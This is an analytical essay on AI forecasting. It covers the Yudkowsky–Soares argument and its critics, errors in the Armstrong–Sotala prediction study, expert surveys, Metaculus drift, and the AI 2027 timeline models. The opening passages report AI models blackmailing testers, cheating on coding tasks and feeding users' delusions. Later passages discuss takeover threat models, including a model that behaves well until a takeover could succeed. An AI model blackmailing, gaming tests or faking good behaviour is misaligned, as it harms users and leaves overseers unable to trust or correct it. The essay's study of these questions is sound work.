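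Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some behaviour as evidence in an online supplement to the book, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots feeding users' delusions. They write that this is just what one would expect if AI systems have "alien drives", and not if making them nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail and cheating are common human vices. Neither side seems to have said beforehand what an alien drive would look like, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle. Settling it may not matter much, because a machine with those vices would also be dangerous if it had superhuman power.

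But if Yudkowsky and Soares cite such misbehaviour as support for their view, they must also count good behaviour against it. Suppose tests had an 80% chance of turning up blackmail under their theory and a 50% chance under the rival theory. Finding it favours their theory by 1.6 to 1, and not finding it would have favoured the rival by 2.5 to 1. Yudkowsky has taught this rule for years, but one reader of the Mechanize essay doubted that he follows it here, and thought that he and Soares would not have changed their minds even if none of the listed cases had happened.

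The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, attacks an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument. In a long interview about the book, he says, Yudkowsky went straight to the consequences of superintelligence without explaining how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to lecturing biologists on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He thinks that after the release of ChatGPT, people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence came began asking what would happen *when* it came, and believed in it with almost evangelical conviction.

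This is wrong as a history of Yudkowsky, who was giving years for the singularity two decades before ChatGPT. Newport's evidence about the technology has also dated quickly. He wrote in 2025 that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, but Anthropic now reports that its model writes most of the company's code. Newport is right that a warning about superintelligence needs some reason to expect superintelligence.

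A safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence gave a reason in the comments. He argued that brains run on some kind of algorithm, that large numbers of people are trying to find algorithms as good, and that twenty years is long enough for several new approaches to AI. He put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at about 50%, and thought anything from 20% to 80% was reasonable. He added that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people should certainly be giving talks about how to fence it in.

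### The predictions he did make

One defender of Yudkowsky argued that whether a theory makes testable predictions depends on which rival it is compared with. The defender's example was a dog in a burning room. Someone who warns that the fire will kill the dog makes plenty of predictions that distinguish them from a person who says the fire will go out, but none that distinguish them from a person who says the fire will grow hotter and somehow leave the dog unharmed. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's predictions differ sharply from those of someone who thinks AGI is impossible this century, but until late on they hardly differ from those of someone who thinks AGI will come and be friendly.

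This describes the problem well but is only a partial defence. Barnett and colleagues hold the second kind of view. Yudkowsky's prediction of powerful AI is no reason to favour his view over those of people who also predicted it.

His record on the way to the end point is mixed.

| What he expected | When he said it | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atom-by-atom nanotechnology, probably by 2012 | 2000 | Failed |
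| A mind takes brilliant programming, not a few principles and a lot of hardware | 2000 | Failed so far |
| Source code is AI's natural domain | 2000 | Held, some twenty years later |
| The singularity well before 2025 | 2001 | Failed |
| AlphaGo would lose to Lee Sedol | 2016 | Failed |
| Strong AI will not come from neuroscience or from merging with machines | 2016 | Holding so far |
| At least a 16% chance of AI reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2021 | It happened |

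The last of these came from a debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress and gave about 8%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky over Christiano by about 2 to 1. Yudkowsky lost on AlphaGo because he underestimated how fast AI would advance. That error damages his reputation as a forecaster but gives little support to the view that AI is far off.

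The failed prediction about programming matters more. In 2000 he expected designers to build a "seed AI" piece by piece, which would then rewrite its own code. Today's systems instead came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and engineers specify comparatively little of what the networks learn. Barnett and colleagues add that neither he nor Soares predicted it would be so easy to make systems this good with language behave in a friendly way, and that after each surprise both have said their theory already allowed for it. A theory compatible with such a large change in the technology may be very general, or it may never have implied much about the technology.

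Nearly all the predictions in the table are about what AI can do and how people would build it, and none of them tests whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### What could count against him before the end

Yudkowsky told Horgan that MIRI's work would be unnecessary if it turned out that there would be no intelligence explosion, that the tricks engineers learn for controlling weaker AI carry over fairly well to superhuman AI, or that all sufficiently advanced minds are nice. He also thought people could look for indirect evidence now. For example, if progress were bound to stall near the human level, chess programs should have shown diminishing returns once they passed the best human players, and he said they had not.

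Yudkowsky differs most clearly from Barnett and colleagues on whether methods for controlling weaker AI will carry over to more powerful AI. In the book, he and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but that the ideas must work on the first try once it is. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Their example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but still can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at similar intermediate levels of power, where people can find and fix faults. They say that this is how language models became so much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

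Gradual progress would give engineers many more chances to learn, but at some point a system would still be able to take over for the first time. How much those chances help depends on whether the lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones. Engineers can partly test that now, because each new generation of models is a small step from weaker to stronger systems. They could write down how well a safety method should work on the next model and check when it arrives. Yudkowsky's view would become less likely if the methods kept working without repair over many generations, and more likely if engineers had to replace them each time. Such a test would not settle the matter, since he can say that a model which predicts that a takeover would fail has every reason to behave well until one could succeed. That reply is consistent, but each time he relies on it, he can claim less of the evidence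 from current systems as support for his view.

Barnett proposes a later test in the Manifold question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. He asks whether Yudkowsky will admit he was wrong within 24 months of AI automating most of the economy, if people are still alive. AI that runs most of the economy would presumably be close to being able to take over, so survival at that stage would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. But the market depends too much on Yudkowsky's willingness to make a public statement, and nobody could collect a payout if everyone died.

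Yudkowsky's defenders can fairly say that people can't wait for an event to confirm a warning if the event would happen only once and leave no survivors. The safety researcher who answered Newport pointed out that nobody demands proof of a fire before moving a heater away from the curtains. But everyone knows which way to move a heater, and the right response to an untested warning may be less clear. In 2000 the untested warning was about nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky's remedy was to build a superintelligence within ten years, which he would now expect to have probably killed everyone if it had succeeded.

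## Ninety-five dated predictions examined together

Four forecasters (Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky) are too few to show whether people who predict when intelligent machines will arrive tend to make the same mistakes. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for such mistakes in a larger collection. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some idea of when a machine would match human thinking.

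### From a remark to a date

The forecasters answered different questions. Some gave a range, some gave a year by which they thought the chance was 50%, and some predicted superintelligence or partial AI, meaning AI short of human ability. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and the median of a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or only for partial AI, he used it unchanged, because the collection contained similar numbers of each. He had to use his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range that starts today or a single date thirty years away.

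Vinge's 1993 essay shows how much such a judgment can matter. His window of 2005 to 2030 has its midpoint in 2017, 24 years ahead. His phrase "within thirty years" gives a midpoint of 2008, 15 years ahead, if we read it as a range, or a date of 2023, 30 years ahead, if we read it as an end date. Only 2017 falls between 16 and 25 years ahead, where Armstrong and Sotala found an unusual number of predictions.

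Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that interval, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Experts often disagreed by fifty years, and seven predictions put the date after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting dates. They had expected this, because people usually develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat and get quick feedback on, and nobody gets feedback about a machine that has never existed. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so they inferred that newer predictions probably had the same errors.

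Forecasters who believed the event had a steady chance of about 3.4% each year would give it even odds of happening within about twenty years. A cluster of predictions around twenty years, though suspicious, could therefore arise even if forecasters had no wish to avoid a test.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and others rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at their date. One of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", appeared 62 times, which matches the number of "experts" in the study. That label seems to have covered both experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. Experts who offered a model or an argument were counted as non-experts.

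As a result, Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but that this was enough to make the comparison nearly useless as evidence about expertise.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people actually did, using categories from AI Impacts.

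| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers do, perhaps because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are the ones who choose to work on it. But AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned version of the collection, has only 13 predictions since 2000 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers and six by each of the remaining groups.

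The predictions still cluster, but less tightly. Armstrong thought that every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. This fifteen-year window holds 36% of the predictions, the same share that a ten-year window held in the original study. Part of the difference may come from the cleaning, in which AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, dates that the same person had repeated within ten years, and surveys that the collection had counted as one prediction each.

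Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader conclusion still held, because experts disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that expertise rarely develops under such conditions. This seems right. If two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one will be badly wrong. But the 2012 study no longer gives any reason to think that experts predict as badly as everyone else.

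The inference from failed predictions has a separate problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. To put numbers on it, suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions have an average horizon of about 17 years, compared with 20 for all twelve, even though forecasters' habits stayed the same. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found that the horizons were the same, so forecasters' habits have probably changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

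AI Impacts compared the predictions directly and found that people writing before and after 2000 looked about equally far ahead, with differences small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all put AI less than thirty years away. Thirty years was the median for the collection, and all six would fall below it by chance about 1.6% of the time.

### Too late to be caught, or just in time to be saved

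People often confuse two suspicions about these dates. Floridi suspects forecasters of choosing dates after their own deaths, so that nobody can embarrass them, while the Maes-Garreau law describes forecasters who choose dates within their lifetimes, so that they can benefit.

Suppose forecasters expect to die at 80, and each suspected bias shifts their dates five years in the convenient direction. The table also includes a forecaster who always says "twenty years".

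| Age when predicting | Just in time to benefit | Just too late to be embarrassed | Always twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 years ahead | 55 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
| 50 | 25 years ahead | 35 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
| 70 | 5 years ahead | 15 years ahead | 20 years ahead |

Both suspicions imply that older people should give much nearer dates. In the cleaned data, AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and the number of years to AI (a correlation of −0.017). This counts against both suspicions, at least as general rules, and fits the last column much better. Saying "twenty years" protects a 70-year-old forecaster from criticism if the prediction fails, because they will probably have died by then, but it gives less protection to a 30-year-old, who will quite possibly still be in the same job at 50.

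Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law more directly. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, they subtracted the expected year of death from the predicted year of AI's arrival. A result of zero means the forecaster predicted that AI would arrive in the year they were expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 results (22%) were within five years of zero. If the results had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about nine would have been in that range. The test did not use the misread column, so the error doesn't affect it.

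It is a better test of the law than of Floridi's suspicion, because it treats a date three years before death the same as a date three years after. Distinguishing the law from the suspicion would require counting how many dates fell before death and how many fell after.

Evidence for the Maes-Garreau law comes mostly from a talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, who neither wrote it up nor kept her data. In 1993 she collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, every forecaster predicted that this would happen in the year they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope about other technologies, and the writer Kevin Kelly named the law after them both in *The Maes-Garreau Point*.

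Kelly's law is looser than the version that Armstrong and Sotala tested. It holds that "most favorable predictions" about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime, not necessarily near its end. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find and reported that half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100. Half falls short of "most" even under this generous assumption, which lets a 30-year-old forecaster satisfy the law with any date in the next seventy years.

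The law may still hold for some predictions. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it should apply most strongly to events that could save the forecaster from death, such as mind uploading or the singularity, and hardly at all to human-level AI. By the same reasoning, it should not apply to people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, since they gain nothing by living to see it. The law is therefore a reason to suspect hopeful forecasters like Kurzweil, while Floridi's suspicion could apply to both hopeful and fearful ones.

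AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements, typically by around a decade, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. This is the reverse of what Floridi's suspicion would suggest, since people who want to avoid embarrassment have more reason to choose a safe, distant date in public than in an anonymous survey. The likely explanation is that people with exciting views are more eager to publish them. If so, a collection of public predictions will make the dates expected in the field look earlier than they are.

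### What the pioneers expected

The same bias affects the legend that early AI researchers all thought success was near. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and a median answer of fifty years, longer than in nearly all later surveys. The survey offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so some who chose fifty may have meant thirty-five. Even so, the median respondent did not expect success by the end of the decade.

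Muehlhauser (2016) reports that about 27% of the respondents expected such machines within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% thought they would take longer. The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, but the third has not been refuted yet. Michie's survey deserves more weight than the few famous quotations from the period, because he asked people who had not volunteered their opinions.

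Some of those quotations are also weaker evidence than they seem. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article was by Brad Darrach, the journalist mistaken for an expert because of the misread column. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot could explore the moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

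Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who in one version expected success in "four to 400 years". A range that wide is hard to prove wrong and conveys little about when to expect success. McCarthy did say what he thought was needed, which was "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

Muehlhauser asked whether past hype should make people discount present forecasts. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, when several leading researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades. A second wave, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial programs that imitated specialists in narrow fields. Only three of the individual forecasts in the collection date from between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with that wave. The popular argument that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level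 machines therefore has only one clear example to support it.

One example should still lower confidence somewhat, because it shows that excellent researchers can be wrong by decades about their own field, but we can't use it to work out how much to discount a forecast made today with different methods. Muehlhauser also warned against reading patterns into the collection. Of its 65 cleaned predictions, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled it worked for an institute that belonged to that circle of futurists, so they may have found predictions because they knew the people who wrote them.

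Muehlhauser was more impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had looked at how the programs worked and argued in 1965 that the techniques of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser had expected a weak attack from an outsider, but he judged the argument largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, though he admitted that hindsight made this easier to see. Such an argument is more useful than a count of past failures because it explains why a particular approach should fail, and it can be proved wrong if that approach succeeds.

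### Where group forecasts stood in 2026

Surveys avoid some of the problems with collected quotations because everyone answers the same question. The best-known series is by AI Impacts, which asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the latest round, gives a median of 2042. AI Impacts asked the questions for that round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

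The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a monthly survey. The institute published its latest dates for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. The third source is Metaculus, which gives more weight to forecasts from users with good records.

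| Group | When asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| The same researchers | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
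| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Copy of 26 July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and several expert-level tests | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Copy of 26 July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test and several easier tests | August 2028 |

The medians span seventy years, and differences in definition explain only part of this. The two AI Impacts questions should have nearly the same answer, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, but the second date is 56 years later. The gap was wider in 2016, when the medians were 2061 and 2138. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks that many of the researchers had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot, so a small change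 of wording had a large effect. If he is right, neither date is a considered opinion, and a change of five years between rounds means little on its own.

Over four survey rounds, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. This trend is hard to dismiss as a habit of always giving a comfortable interval, which would have moved the date eight years later over that period instead of 19 years earlier. The question has stayed the same, which makes this better evidence than a comparison between different surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the third round, also reports forecasts that people can check soon. Its 2,778 researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing site from scratch or write a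 song indistinguishable from a popular musician's.

Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest round replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found researchers to invite. The answers also predate almost two years of rapid progress.

In the institute's figures, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 date applies only if that happens. Someone who holds both views would give AGI about a 40% chance of existing by 2050 and even odds some years later.

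Questions about what panelists will agree on can also mislead. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that an earlier report had presented an answer of 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match. An expert could be certain that AI will progress slowly and still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording.

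Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes newer but much weaker evidence, a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The median respondent therefore expects AGI around 2030. The exact figures don't mean much with so few respondents, but it is striking that about a fifth think AGI already exists while others think it is decades away.

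Forecasters' recent accuracy doesn't yet show whose timeline to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025's progress slightly better, but the difference wasn't significant. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will follow.

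### A date that moves away

The easier Metaculus question is a good test of the complaint that the date always recedes. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, about 11 months later, the median had moved back about 16 months to 23 August 2028. The predicted wait had therefore grown from under 20 months to about 25 months.

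The choice of starting month affects whether AI seems to be getting closer or being postponed. August 2025 was a low point for the median, so measuring from then suggests that forecasters keep postponing AI. In a copy from February 2025, Metaculus gave 21 October 2027. Over the next 17 months, the median moved only ten months later, so the expected wait fell from about 32 months to 25.

A consistent forecaster should also postpone the expected date somewhat as time passes without the event. In August 2025, Metaculus users collectively gave a 25% chance that the event would come before 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, the forecast gave the event about a 36% chance of happening by 26 July 2026. It had not happened by then, so the new median should be the date by which the original forecast had covered that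 36% plus half of the remaining 64%. That total is 68%, which the original forecast reached in July 2029. A smoother curve would put the new median a few months earlier.

So a forecaster who learned only that the event had not happened in those 11 months should have moved the median later by about two years, but the actual median moved by 16 months. Perhaps other news made the event seem closer, or some users never updated their old forecasts. Either way, the shift does not suggest that users were avoiding a test. There is still evidence against their original forecast, because an outcome they had given a 36% chance did not occur.

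The median forecast for the harder question barely changed. The question's requirements include answering expert-level questions, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, specifies a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send images and audio. The median was 31 July 2032 in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki recorded September 2032 in March 2026. By July 2026 it was October 2032, two or three months later than it had been 17 months before. Forecasts with distant dates usually move less as time passes, because they assign little probability to the first year or two, and so little is ruled out when those years pass without the event.

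Metaculus users' forecasts from February 2025 seem inconsistent. The users expected the first superintelligence about 42 months after weakly general AI. Their median date for weakly general AI was October 2027, which puts superintelligence in April 2031, more than a year before their median for the first general AI system. Medians can't strictly be added, and different people may have answered each question. But it is hard to see how a superintelligence could arrive before a general AI system that can pass a programming interview and build with Lego.

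Alexander measured the same kind of drift among AI researchers. In both 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 specific achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The predicted dates would not have changed if the researchers had kept to their original forecasts, and would have moved six years later if they had kept placing each achievement the same number of years away. The median change was three years.

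This postponement can be checked against events, because some of the achievements had already happened or were about to. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, but in 2022 they moved the date to 2025. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks about three months after the second survey, in which the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

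## AI 2027: a forecast that its authors grade

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the path to superintelligence nearly month by month. Readers can therefore check it as events unfold, whereas a survey median gives them almost nothing to check until its date arrives. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since publicly graded their predictions. No group of believers seems to have published a more explicit timeline.

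The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario's five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, the blogger who also analysed the AI Impacts surveys; Thomas Larsen, a former safety researcher at MIRI; Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard.

### The scenario and its two endings

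AI 2027 tells the story of an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI model to help build the next, and a Chinese rival that steals one of the models. It uses a multiplier to track how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. The multiplier is 10 if OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in ten weeks without it.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Multiplier |
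|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding agents speed up AI research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | A model nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI researcher vastly better than the best human one | Not given |
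| December 2027 | Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Not given |

AI 2027 assigns dates to Good's intelligence explosion and allows for some of Thorstad's objections. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed in March 2027, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast because experiments still need scarce computing power.

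The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the company's newest model after a whistleblower leaks evidence that it is working against the company. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the model, and AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control. The authors recommend neither ending. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way to avoid it from the same starting point.

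### From the length of tasks to a date

The timeline rests on METR's measurements of AI systems' "time horizon". A system's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. According to *AI 2027*, the horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person years.

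The forecasters turn this into a date by estimating the horizon a superhuman coder would need, counting the doublings between today's horizon and that one, and multiplying by the time each doubling takes. They then allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real engineering work. Because they are unsure of every input, they run the calculation many times with different values and get a range of dates.

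An invented example shows which inputs matter. Suppose today's best system can do one-hour tasks. The table gives the number of months until the best system can do tasks that take one working year (2,000 hours) or three working years.

| Assumption about doublings | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes seven months | 77 | 88 |
| Each takes four months | 44 | 50 |
| The first takes four months and each later one 10% less than the last | 27 | 29 |

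The assumption about doublings changes the answer by more than four years, compared with two to eleven months for tripling the required horizon. As with Good's machines, all the doublings in the last row fit into a finite time, 40 months in this case, after which the system could do tasks of any length.

METR measured the two steady rates, but it takes judgment to say whether the doublings will keep getting shorter and what horizon a superhuman coder needs. In December 2025 the project replaced the original model with a more detailed one, which still depends on such judgments. The new model has 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the one that governs acceleration could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

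In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. It added a method based on "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that AI could replace the engineers once uplift reached 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so AI could replace the engineers around May 2028.

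Present uplift is uncertain, though. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's predictions before setting his own inputs for uplift.

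### A physicist's objections to the model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) published the best-known attack on the original model, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal found the model fairly simple, at around 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerns the accelerating curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had independently tried the simulation and set the probability of acceleration to roughly zero because it looked suspicious.

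The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what a model is for. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong conceptual justification nor a good match with existing data. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes but rejected most of the criticisms. They argued that the future of AI is harder to model than anything physicists study, that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. They compared their project to war games in which military planners rehearse an invasion of Taiwan.

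The comparison to a war game defends the scenario better than it defends the model, because a war game can be useful without predicting when the war will start, whereas the model exists to produce a date. A model also isn't always better than intuition alone, since a precise-looking output can make people more confident than the inputs justify. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that it is useful to probe the gaps, but that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places.

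Lifland had not fully trusted the model either. Its output for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected undiscovered errors. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By then the team had also discovered that the curve on the scenario's graph of time horizons was wrong, and had replaced it.

### Why 2027 was not the median

Many readers took the title AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors had called 2027 their most likely single year, which can differ from the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance passes 50%.

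Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's had never been as early as 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for AGI up to January 2026, with reasons for most of the changes. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

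| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The timeline model, plus Lifland's allowance for its faults |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, adjusted by judgment |
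| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; the success of coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |

Press reports made the delay look larger than it was. Antena 3, following the Guardian, reported that the forecast for AI that codes on its own had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that the new forecast for superintelligence was 2034. The project replied that such articles had compared its old most likely year with output from the new model, and had attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for AGI had moved by two or three years.

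### Learning or evasion

These medians moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. A forecaster who only wanted to avoid being caught would move the date later each time it got close. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the reversal and attributed it to new data, including METR's results for three recent models. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) records that a researcher outside the group also shifted toward later dates in 2025, cutting the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

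In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was a little over three years away. A year later it was still a little over three years away, so his date had slipped by about a year. Time passing without AGI can explain only part of that slip, because a forecast centred on 2028 can't have given much probability to AGI arriving in the first twelve months.

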